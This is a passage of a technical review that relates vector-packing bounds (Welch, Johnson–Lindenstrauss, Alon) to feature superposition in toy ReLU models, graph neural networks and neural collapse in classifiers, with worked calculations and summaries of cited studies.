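The mean squared overlap of the random set is only 7% above the limit. This difference would be easy to detect in a perfectly random set, because the mean varies so little, but regularities in real vectors can hide it. For example, a faint component shared by all the vectors could add 0.004 to every overlap. If the overlaps otherwise averaged zero, this would raise the mean squared overlap by 0.000016, slightly more than the whole gap between random and optimal.

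The difference is much bigger for the largest overlap. When n is large but ln n is small compared with d, Cai and colleagues show that d times the square of the largest overlap is about 4 ln n − ln ln n, plus a random term whose size hardly depends on n. In this example the largest positive overlap is typically 0.096, more than six times the Welch limit, and the largest absolute overlap is slightly higher.

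Some arrangements come much closer to this limit than random directions do, at least for a smaller set of vectors. One example uses a Hadamard matrix, a square array of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular. Such a matrix exists for every size that is a power of two. We combine the 4,096 coordinate axes with the 4,096 rows of a Hadamard matrix, dividing each row by 64 to give it unit length. Vectors within each group are perpendicular, and any axis and any row have an absolute overlap of exactly 1/64, or about 0.0156. Among 8,192 random vectors in the same space, the largest absolute overlap would be about 0.09.

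The extreme angles can therefore reveal unusually tight or wide spacing that the average misses. Cai and colleagues propose a test that rejects randomness when the smallest angle in a set is too small. In simulations in five dimensions, it rejected randomness in 99% of trials for normally distributed data with a correlation of 0.9 between coordinates. For points drawn evenly from a cube, whose directions are only slightly uneven, it did so in 7% of trials, barely above its false-alarm rate.

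### How many directions fit under a tolerance

Suppose that we allow overlaps up to some tolerance ε in absolute value. How many vectors can we fit into d dimensions? The probability that two random vectors exceed the tolerance is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of n vectors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that at least one of them fails cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for each pair. (This step is called the union bound.) The sum is less than n²e^(−dε²/2), which is at most 1 as long as

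n ≤ e^(dε²/4)

At any such n, some random sets have no pair above the tolerance, so a suitable arrangement exists.

Choosing the vectors one at a time guarantees many more. Each chosen vector rules out the region of the sphere that overlaps with it by more than ε, which is at most a fraction 2e^(−dε²/2) of the sphere. We can add another vector until the excluded regions cover the sphere, so at least ½e^(dε²/2) vectors fit. The table shows both guarantees for 4,096 dimensions.

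| Tolerance ε | One random set | Chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 |
| 0.10 | 28,000 | 390 million |
| 0.15 | 10 billion | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.20 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

These are lower limits, and they are poor at small tolerances. At 0.05, both are below the 4,096 vectors in an ordinary set of axes, and the Hadamard construction fits 8,192 vectors at a tolerance of only 0.0156. For random sets at larger tolerances, the first formula's exponent is nearly right. At ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees 28,000 vectors, while about 100,000 random vectors would have an even chance of all staying within the tolerance.

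There is also an upper limit. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, considers n vectors whose absolute overlaps are all at most ε, with ε between 1/√n and 1/2. He proves that

d ≥ c ln n / (ε² ln(1/ε))

for some positive constant c. The number of vectors can therefore grow at most exponentially in dε² ln(1/ε). The lower and upper limits on the exponent differ by a factor of order ln(1/ε), and since the theorem leaves c unspecified, it gives a growth rate and no definite count.

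Alon's proof extends the argument behind the Welch bound. He takes the table of all overlaps and raises every entry to a power p. The diagonal entries stay 1, while the others shrink to at most εᵖ. The new entries are inner products of longer vectors, whose entries are products of p coordinates of the original vectors. For p = 2, these longer vectors are the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ that limited the size of equiangular tight frames. The longer vectors lie in a space of at most (d + p − 1)!/(p!(d − 1)!) dimensions and, by the Welch argument, this space is too small for a very large set of vectors with such small overlaps. Choosing p to suit n and ε then gives the bound on d.

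### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for these counts. The lemma is more general and concerns mapping n points into a space of fewer dimensions while nearly preserving all the distances between them. A number of dimensions proportional to (ln n)/ε² is enough to keep every distance within a factor of 1 + ε, up to an overall change of scale, and a suitable random linear map achieves this with positive probability.

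Applying the lemma to n perpendicular unit vectors and the origin gives n nearly perpendicular directions. The lemma nearly preserves the vectors' distances from the origin and the distances between their tips, so their lengths stay close to 1 and the angles between them stay close to 90 degrees. The number of directions is exponential in dε², as in the direct calculation.

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for nearly the full range of useful tolerances ε, some sets of n points need on the order of (ln n)/ε² dimensions, even if the map is nonlinear. Their result does not remove the factor ln(1/ε) from Alon's bound, because their point sets contain more than perpendicular vectors. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled the remaining range. Up to a constant factor, the number of dimensions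 needed in the worst case is the smallest of the original dimension, n − 1, and ln(2 + ε²n)/ε².

Jain's map can use fewer dimensions than an ordinary random one when ε is close to 1/√n. The usual proof draws a single random matrix, which must approximately preserve the distance between every pair of points. Jain instead changes a matrix in small random steps and stops altering any distance whose error has reached a set limit. When ε²n is about ln n, this reduces the required dimension from order n to order n(ln ln n)/(ln n). At a fixed tolerance such as 0.1 and very large n, it reduces the dimension by at most a constant factor.

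### Claims of billions of concepts

The exponential formulas are the basis for claims that a language model has room for billions or trillions of concepts. The post *how much superposition is there* calculates that 10 trillion random concept vectors in 8,192 dimensions interfere less than 100,000 in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2. The formula from Cai and colleagues gives a consistent result, with a largest overlap of about 0.12 for the first set and 0.23 for the second. For n vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap grows roughly as the square root of (ln n)/d, so it stays about the same if the number of vectors is squared and the dimension is doubled.

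These counts depend heavily on the tolerance ε. In 4,096 dimensions, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the number of random vectors guaranteed to stay within it from 28,000 to 10 billion. The tolerance a network can work with depends on how it reads its features and how many are active together, so it can't be derived from the mathematics alone.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to estimate the tolerance ε from a model's token vectors and also finds that the resulting capacity is exponentially sensitive to ε. Guha sets ε to the mean overlap plus two standard deviations and describes this rule as a heuristic. For random vectors the rule gives about 2/√d, or 0.03 in 4,096 dimensions, so the estimate can reflect the model's width rather than how much overlap the model tolerates. A packing formula also requires every pair to stay below ε, but about 2% of random pairs exceed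 this estimate, which is 49 million pairs in a set of 65,536 vectors.

Even if the overlap between every pair of vectors is bounded, it may not be possible to recover features from sums of many vectors, as Shi and colleagues point out. Suppose 100 features have perpendicular unit vectors, and we add another feature whose vector u is their sum divided by 10. Then u also has unit length and overlaps with each of the others by only 0.1. But if all 100 original features are active at strength 1, the activation vector is 10u, which is also what the added feature would produce alone at strength 10, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

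### A score relative to random and optimal

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, combine the two reference values in a single score, the Welch-normalised overlap. If q is the mean squared overlap of a set and b is the lowest value that the Welch bound allows (zero when n ≤ d), the score is

(q − b) / (1/d − b)

It is 0 for an optimal set, 1 for a typical random set and above 1 for a set that overlaps more than random vectors do.

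Like any measure based on the mean squared overlap, the score can be 0 even if some vectors coincide. It also becomes very sensitive at high load, because for n > d the denominator equals (d − 1)/(d(n − 1)), which is close to 1/n. In the example with 65,536 vectors, the shift of 0.004 in every overlap would raise the score by about 1. In small sets, the score varies widely by chance. Four random vectors in four dimensions have an average score of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

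The score also depends on d. Pertl and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the vectors effectively use, then compute the score within that subspace. Three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane score 0 when d is 2, but the same vectors score 4 if the plane lies in a 16-dimensional layer and d is 16. With their method, a low score means that the vectors are well spread within the dimensions they use, even if the network leaves most of its dimensions unused.

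The networks in this study take graphs as input, meaning sets of nodes joined by links. Each layer updates a node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, and a pooling step then combines all the node vectors into one for the whole graph. In the first experiment, the graphs were chains of 20 nodes, and each node was either blank or one of 16 types. The network had to detect which types occurred on two adjacent nodes. Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer and trained 16 networks at each setting, for three common architectures.

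As the width increased, the overlap score fell, rose when the width was near 16 (the number of classes), then fell again. The proposed explanation is that the network uses extra width near that point to form new features, and spreads them out only later. After pooling, the score for the classes' average vectors approached the optimum of 0. Before pooling, the score for the directions of linear probes for each node's type and its neighbours' types often stayed near 1 or above.

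A score near 1 is hard to interpret here because a badly estimated direction is partly random. The study kept any probe that scored at least 0.6 on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so some of the directions may be noisy.

Noise cannot easily explain the overlap in the second experiment. The networks had to recognise combinations of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons in a graph, using layers of 16 dimensions. Those layers had room for four perpendicular probe directions, yet many runs scored well above 1. In the architecture with the most overlap, 88% of runs had at least one pair of node-level probes with an absolute overlap above 0.9, compared with 44% in the architecture with the least. Fewer than one in 100,000 sets of four random directions in 16 dimensions would have such a pair.

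The nearly parallel probes were most often for triangles and squares, or for pentagons and hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to how the networks pass information along links, since detectors for cycles of similar length have to reuse many of the same short paths. Many of these networks still classified the graphs accurately, and the overlap was usually much lower after pooling. With four times as many dimensions as features, lack of space cannot explain directions this close together.

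## Small networks that store more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had defined. This let them read the feature directions from the weights instead of estimating them, so the directions can be compared directly with packing theory.

### The ReLU toy model

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with high probability and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. We write p for the probability that a feature is active. The network compresses the n values into d numbers, h = Wx, where W is a d × n matrix and d is smaller than n. It then reconstructs the input as

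x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the feature direction wᵢ, which need not have unit length here. The network uses the same vector to store a feature and to read it back. It also learns the bias b, which shifts each output up or down before the ReLU. Training reduces the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. Rotating all the columns of W together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so for a given bias the loss depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them.

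In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stores only the most important features, one per dimension, however rarely they are active.

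The best arrangement switches abruptly as p or the features' relative importance changes. Elhage and colleagues showed this for two features in one dimension by comparing the losses of three solutions: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing both in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the same case without a bias. It showed that the network can also store both features in the same direction, representing roughly their sum, when both are important and often active.

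### The loss with one active feature

Opposite directions work so well because, when features are rare, most inputs with any active features have just one. With five features, each active with probability p = 0.01, about 4.8% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 0.1% have more.

Suppose that only feature i is active, at strength 1. Then h = wᵢ, and the network outputs ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ) for feature i and ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ) for every other feature j. Adding up the errors for each choice of i gives

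L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)² over i ≠ j

The first sum is small if the network reproduces each feature well, and the second sum is the cost of interference. If all vectors have unit length, all importances are 1 and the biases are zero, the first sum vanishes and the interference cost is

Σ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)² over i ≠ j

A positive overlap adds its square to the loss, while a negative overlap adds nothing, because the ReLU turns the negative output into the correct value of zero. Without the ReLU, every overlap would add its square, and the squares would sum to the frame potential minus n. Reversing a vector therefore doesn't change the linear network's loss, which treats the vectors as lines, but it can change the ReLU network's loss, which treats them as points.

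This difference explains why the linear network gains nothing from storing extra features. By the Welch argument, interference among n unit vectors in d dimensions adds at least n(n − d)/d to the loss, while dropping n − d features adds only n − d. Shortening the vectors can reduce the total loss to n − d, but no lower.

When inputs have one active feature, the ReLU network's loss is zero for any set of unit vectors in which no two have a positive overlap. By Rankin's theorem, such sets exist for up to 2d vectors, and for d + 2 to 2d vectors they are exactly the solutions of the Tammes problem. In this range, packing theory predicts the best arrangements, though there are usually several.

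With more than 2d vectors in d dimensions, some overlaps must be positive, and the bias becomes important. For example, neighbouring unit vectors in a regular pentagon overlap by 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove all interference between them, but it would also erase any feature weaker than 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn a slightly negative bias and lengthen the vectors to compensate.

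### Three features in a plane

A network can store three features in two dimensions as unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, at strength t, the values before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU changes the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly at every strength, as Shi and colleagues point out.

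If all three features are active at strength t, the three vectors cancel and h = 0. An input with no active features also gives h = 0, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. More generally, adding the same amount to all three feature values never changes h. The triangle therefore loses the input's component along (1, 1, 1), which matters little as long as the three features are rarely active together.

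Inputs with two active features are more common, and they help determine which arrangement is best. The main alternative to the triangle in the plane is an opposite pair with the third feature at right angles to both. Neither arrangement makes errors when only one feature is active. When both members of an opposite pair are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is 1/3. In the triangle, any two active features interfere, but each one's output is too low by at most half the other's strength. The expected squared error is 1/8 for each of the three pairs, or 3/8 in total.

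The opposite pair therefore has a slightly lower loss when p is very small. If active features always had strength 1, the totals would be 2 for the opposite pair and 1.5 for the triangle, so the triangle would be better. Elhage and colleagues called the equilateral triangle optimal for three equally important, equally rare features, but which arrangement is better evidently depends on how the feature strengths vary.

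### Feature capacity

Elhage and colleagues introduced a measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies. They called it feature dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied the same quantity under the name capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum includes j = i, so for unit vectors the capacity is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all other features. The capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and, by convention, 0 for a feature that the network drops. In a pentagon, for example, each vector has two overlaps of 0.309 and two of −0.809. Their squares add to 1.5, so the capacity is 1/2.5, or 2/5.

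| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees from the other. Its capacity is exactly 3/8 only if each square lies 0.577 from the centre, which makes the eight vectors a tight frame. In the antiprism that solves the Tammes problem for eight points, the squares are slightly closer together and the capacity is 0.366.

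In every row, capacity times the number of features equals the number of dimensions. The total can never be greater. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove this using the d × d matrix F = WWᵀ, which we assume to be invertible. The denominator of Cᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ)

so Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Summing these upper limits over all features gives the trace of F⁻¹F, which is the d × d identity matrix, so the total is d.

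The capacities add up to d only if the inequality is an equality for every feature, which requires each wᵢ to be an eigenvector of F. Because F is symmetric, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features fall into mutually perpendicular blocks, one for each eigenvalue. Each block satisfies the tight-frame condition within its own subspace, although its vectors may differ in length. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that every matrix with full total capacity has this form.

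In the triangular bipyramid, for example, the triangle and the opposite pair are each a tight frame within their own subspace, although the whole shape is not a tight frame. The three features in the triangle have a capacity of 2/3 each and the two in the pair have 1/2 each, which adds up to 3, the number of dimensions.

Like the frame potential, capacity ignores the sign of an overlap. Two features stored in opposite directions have the same capacities as two stored in the same direction, even though a ReLU can separate the opposite pair and no decoder can separate features that share a direction. A feature's capacity therefore does not measure how accurately a network can recover it.

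### Plateaus as features become rarer

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, varying how often the features were active, to see which arrangements training produces in a larger space. The vectors had lengths of about 1 for stored features and about 0 for dropped ones, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly equalled the number of stored features.

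As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, but the increase was uneven. The number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range, where the features formed opposite pairs, one pair to each dimension. The capacities of individual features clustered at the values in the table. Elhage and colleagues identified the corresponding shapes by drawing a link between every two features that overlapped. The resulting graphs split into small separate groups, each in its own subspace.

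Separate groups limit interference when several features are active, because a feature can only interfere with others in its own group. With 30 opposite pairs, each feature has only one other that can interfere with it. In a less orderly arrangement of 60 vectors, each could overlap with all 59 others, and many small overlaps could add up on the same input.

The same values appeared during training. In a network that eventually stored its features in opposite pairs, the capacities of individual features jumped from one value to another, and the loss fell suddenly at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models might consist of many such small jumps, but didn't test this.

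### How far the Thomson problem predicts the shapes

For unit vectors with zero bias, Elhage and colleagues described the interference term as a generalised Thomson problem with an unusual energy function. Several of the shapes they found solve the Thomson problem on an ordinary sphere: the tetrahedron for four points, the octahedron for six and the square antiprism for eight. The antiprism is the most striking match because a cube might seem a more natural arrangement of eight points.

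For five and seven points, the Thomson solutions are bipyramids, whose points do not all have equivalent positions. The networks' capacities clustered at 2/3 and 1/2, the values for a triangular bipyramid's triangle and its opposite pair, and not at 3/5, the average for the whole shape. A pentagonal bipyramid likewise splits into a pentagon and a pair. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this splitting might explain why shapes from three dimensions appear in a 30-dimensional space, since the best arrangements in high dimensions may often combine small shapes in perpendicular subspaces.

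The agreement is clearest at the long plateau, where 60 points in 30 dimensions form a cross polytope, which is universally optimal and therefore solves both the Thomson and Tammes problems. At loads between 1 and 2, perpendicular groups of pairs, triangles and tetrahedra solve the Tammes problem but not necessarily the Thomson problem. For five points in three dimensions, for example, every Tammes solution has zero loss when one feature is active, but only the triangular bipyramid minimizes the Thomson energy.

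With five features in three dimensions, inputs with two active features determine which of these solutions has the lower loss. By the calculation above, the bipyramid has an expected squared error of 3/8 for its triangle and 1/3 for its opposite pair, or 0.71 in total. An octahedron without one corner, which has two opposite pairs and a feature with its own dimension, has a total of 0.67. When features are very rare, the octahedron without one corner therefore has a slightly lower loss than the bipyramid, although its Thomson energy is higher.

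Another difference is that the Thomson problem fixes the number of points in advance. The network can drop features, so training determines the number of points as well as their positions.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to their toy model. For most of this work, they studied identical, independent features. When they made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the pentagon first stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, it was left out and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

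### Pentagons and hexagons

In two dimensions, the solution to the Thomson problem for n points is a regular polygon with n corners. But the toy network usually stores at most five features, however many it receives. Elhage and colleagues noted that their models do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon.

One explanation is a trade-off between two sources of loss. Each dropped feature adds a fixed amount, while each additional stored feature moves the others closer together and increases interference. *Feature Geometry in Toy Models* (Shreyans Jain, 2025) presents a derivation by Tom Henighan in which the total loss is lowest at five features. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions and includes only interference between nearest neighbours.

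*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) reaches a different answer, using an exact formula for the loss when every input has exactly one active feature. With six features, the loss is 0.069 for the pentagon, which drops the sixth feature, and 0.048 for the hexagon, which stores all six. Storing the sixth feature removes the 0.056 of loss that came from dropping it, but adds only 0.035 in errors across the six features.

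In this limit, the pentagon is not the best arrangement, but training can still stall there. Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They also calculated each point's local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings have almost the same loss. The coefficient is lower for the pentagon (7) than for the hexagon (8.5), partly because the dropped feature's bias can take any negative value without changing the loss. In their experiments, training tended to move to arrangements with a lower loss and a higher coefficient.

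Shreyans Jain's experiments with six features also suggest that some networks get stuck. Some random starting points led to a pentagon and others to a hexagon. In one run that ended in a pentagon, the missing feature had a high loss but received only small gradient updates. When Jain replaced only that feature's initial weights with those from a run that had produced a hexagon and trained again, the network formed a hexagon.

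The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent left features unlearned at every setting Jain tried. Three adaptive optimisers, RMSProp, Adam and AdamW, produced superposition, but whether they reached a hexagon depended on the starting point. These results come from a few runs at one level of sparsity, and Jain does not report how often each shape occurred.

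The exact formula leaves out inputs with several active features. These inputs probably increase the loss more for a hexagon than for a pentagon, so the pentagon may still be best when features are less rare. Two-dimensional networks are also unusually hard to train. Elhage and colleagues found three-dimensional networks much easier to train, and for two dimensions they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

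### Small datasets

The experiments so far used a practically unlimited supply of fresh inputs. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. The network had two hidden dimensions. Each input had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and was scaled to unit length.

On small datasets, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon. Henighan and colleagues extended the definition of capacity to training examples and found values close to 2/T, as expected for such a polygon. The networks had memorised the examples instead of learning the features that made them up.

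A network can store many examples in two dimensions but only about five features, because the examples all had the same length, whereas a feature's strength varies from 0 to 1. The examples were also almost perpendicular in the input space, since each had about ten active features and two examples rarely shared one. When the network reproduces one example, a negative bias can remove the contribution of its neighbours on the polygon, and larger weights can restore the correct output. The same bias would erase a feature when it is weak. If its arithmetic were infinitely precise, the network could memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length.

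On large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other 9,995. Each of the five had a capacity somewhat below 2/5, probably because many tiny overlaps with the other features added up. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and the error on new data rose before falling again.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages but saw the pentagon emerge at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. In his further tests with two hidden dimensions, networks began to learn features once each had appeared roughly ten times in the data. The pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

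A disorderly set of feature directions therefore doesn't show that a network's representation lacks geometric order. The order may be in the examples.

### A quadratic network with larger blocks

Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that has to compute something from its features instead of reconstructing them. The target is a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network computes |Wx|² + b. The feature values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

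(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over i ≠ j

where κ is the mean of xᵢ⁴, the fourth moment. It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

The interference term is now the plain squared overlap, so negative overlaps cost as much as positive ones, and frame theory applies directly. It also gives the condition under which sharing dimensions is worthwhile. Suppose that all n features have importance 1. Storing d of them at right angles and dropping the rest costs (κ − 1)(n − d). Storing all of them as a tight frame, with the best common length, costs

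2(κ − 1)n(n − d) / ((κ − 1)d + 2(n − d))

At any load, sharing dimensions gives a lower loss than dropping features exactly when the fourth moment κ is greater than 3, the value for a normal distribution. If each feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, κ is 1.8/p, so sharing gives a lower loss when each feature is active less than 60% of the time.

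When features differ in importance and κ is above 3, the optimal allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each, gives the least important none, and has those in between share dimensions. Capacity is divided among the sharing features so that a little more would reduce the loss by the same amount for each. When κ is 3 or less, a network can reach the optimum without sharing by storing only the d most important features. These thresholds depend on the quadratic loss and do not carry over to the ReLU toy model.

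The quadratic network also puts all features that share dimensions into one large block, while the ReLU network forms small polygons and polyhedra. Scherlis and colleagues explain this difference by the fact that, within a block, a feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length. One large block can divide capacity in any proportion, but that division then fixes the relative lengths of all its vectors. This constraint does no harm in the quadratic network, because the optimal lengths already follow the same rule. Several small blocks allow lengths to vary more freely, which seems to suit the ReLU network better.

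The sign of the overlaps probably matters too. Sixty equal-length vectors in 30 dimensions have the same quadratic loss whether they form opposite pairs or any other tight frame, so the quadratic loss doesn't favor pairs, while the ReLU loss does.

### What full capacity implies

Ivanov and colleagues based a more general theory on the eigenvectors of F = WWᵀ. They trained 3,200 ReLU toy networks with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions and many levels of sparsity. In nearly all of them, the total capacity was close to d. Assuming this, they proved that every feature lies in a single eigenspace of F and that the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame.

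The theory also describes features that span more than one eigenspace, using the fraction of a feature's squared length that lies in each. One can calculate these fractions for any weight matrix. In the toy networks with the rarest features, total capacity fell slightly short of d, and a few features spread over many eigenspaces.

The proof does not explain why capacity is nearly full. Even at full capacity, the vectors can form different shapes. Thirty opposite pairs have a single eigenvalue, so the theorem implies only that the 60 vectors form a tight frame in 30 dimensions, as many other arrangements do. Similarly, reversing one of the three vectors in a triangle leaves every capacity at 2/3, but two pairs now overlap by +1/2 and interfere through the ReLU. Identifying a shape therefore requires the full table of overlaps, which Ivanov and colleagues compare with a catalogue of symmetric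 patterns. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that gradient descent keeps such arrangements stable.

Nearly full capacity is also less remarkable at high load, because random vectors come close to it too. By the formula for random overlaps, 1,024 random unit vectors in 16 dimensions have a total capacity of about 15.8, almost the maximum. In 512 dimensions their total is only about 342, so a trained network that comes close to 512 has arranged its features much better than chance. Ivanov and colleagues checked the assumption of full capacity only in toy models, and they note that their results are especially clean there because the network reads features with the same matrix that stores them.

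## Class directions in trained classifiers

In the toy networks, training determined how many features to store and where to put them. A classifier has a fixed list of n classes, with one vector for each, and each input has only one correct class. There is therefore no interference between features active at the same time, which makes the comparison with packing theory more direct.

### Neural collapse

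A classifier's score for class c is ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c, where h is the input's last-layer embedding, w_c is the class vector and b_c is a bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. It stays above zero even when the network classifies every training example correctly, so training can continue past that point.

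*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes four changes late in training, together called neural collapse. The embeddings of all training examples in a class converge to their mean. Once their average is subtracted, the class means converge to equal lengths and an overlap of −1/(n − 1) for every pair, where n is the number of classes, so they form a regular simplex. The class vectors converge to the same simplex up to a common scale, a property known as self-duality. Finally, the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the example's embedding.

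Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with equally many examples per class. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and kept the one with the best final test error for each of the 21 combinations of classifier and dataset. During training, the standard deviation of the cosines between centred class means fell towards zero, and so did the cosines' average distance from −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of classes. The ratio of variation within classes to variation between them also shrank, and continued to do so well after the training error reached zero.

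An average cosine of −1/(n − 1) is weak evidence of a simplex on its own. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that n centred vectors sum to zero, so if their lengths are equal, their average cosine is −1/(n − 1) in any arrangement. For example, four vectors at the corners of a square have two cosines of −1 and four of 0, which average −1/3, as in a tetrahedron. The evidence for a simplex is that the individual cosines become equal across pairs, which Papyan and colleagues measured.

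Random directions also come close to a simplex when there are few classes. Ten random directions in 512 dimensions, after subtracting their mean, have overlaps near −1/9, the simplex value, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Near-equal angles between ten class means are therefore unremarkable. Training removes the remaining variation and, more importantly, collapses each class onto its mean, which no random arrangement of class directions would produce.

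### Why a simplex minimises cross-entropy

Most explanations of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, where "features" means embeddings. This model leaves out the inputs and the earlier layers, and treats every embedding as a vector that training can place anywhere. It assumes that a large enough network could map its training examples to any embeddings.

Some limit on length is necessary, because longer vectors can reduce the loss indefinitely. Suppose all class vectors and embeddings have length 1, there are no biases, and the scores are divided by a temperature τ before the softmax. With one embedding h_k for each class k, the margin over class j is

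m_kj = ⟨w_k − w_j, h_k⟩

and the loss for class k is

log(1 + Σ e^(−m_kj/τ)) over j ≠ k

Alcala and colleagues give a short proof that the simplex is optimal when each embedding h_k equals its class vector w_k. The same approach works when the two are free to differ.

The exponential function is convex, so replacing the margins of one class with their average m never raises its loss. The loss then becomes log(1 + (n − 1)e^(−m/τ)), which is convex in m, so replacing the class averages with a single overall average never raises the mean loss. The loss also decreases as m grows, so the largest possible average margin gives a lower bound on the mean loss.

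Let w̄ be the mean of the class vectors. The average margin of class k is n/(n − 1) times ⟨w_k − w̄, h_k⟩, which is at most n/(n − 1) times the length of w_k − w̄. The squares of these lengths average 1 − |w̄|², so the lengths average at most 1, and the overall average margin is at most n/(n − 1). To reach this limit and keep the loss unchanged in the earlier steps, the class vectors must sum to zero, each embedding must equal its class vector, and all overlaps must be −1/(n − 1). The class vectors then form the simplex, which exists when n is at most d + 1.

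The simplex has only a small advantage over perpendicular class vectors when there are many classes. Perpendicular vectors give margins of 1, while the simplex gives 1.11 for ten classes and 1.001 for 1,000.

### What free embeddings leave out

The model has no inputs, so it cannot explain why some classes are harder to separate than others, or what happens to new examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test data, and describes several settings in which more collapse on training data went with worse test performance. In the original experiments, test accuracy rose between the point of zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of 21 cases. The median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, but accuracy for DenseNet on ImageNet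 fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the hypothesis more broadly, stating that measurements of feature layers in deep networks do not support it. The disagreement may stem partly from different conditions, since Papyan and colleagues made their claim for the last layer, on training examples, after long training.

The model also leaves out depth. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) put one or more linear layers after the free embeddings and trained without a penalty on length. The simplex is the best solution with one layer, but it is only a local optimum with two layers and at least six classes, or with three or more layers and at least four classes.

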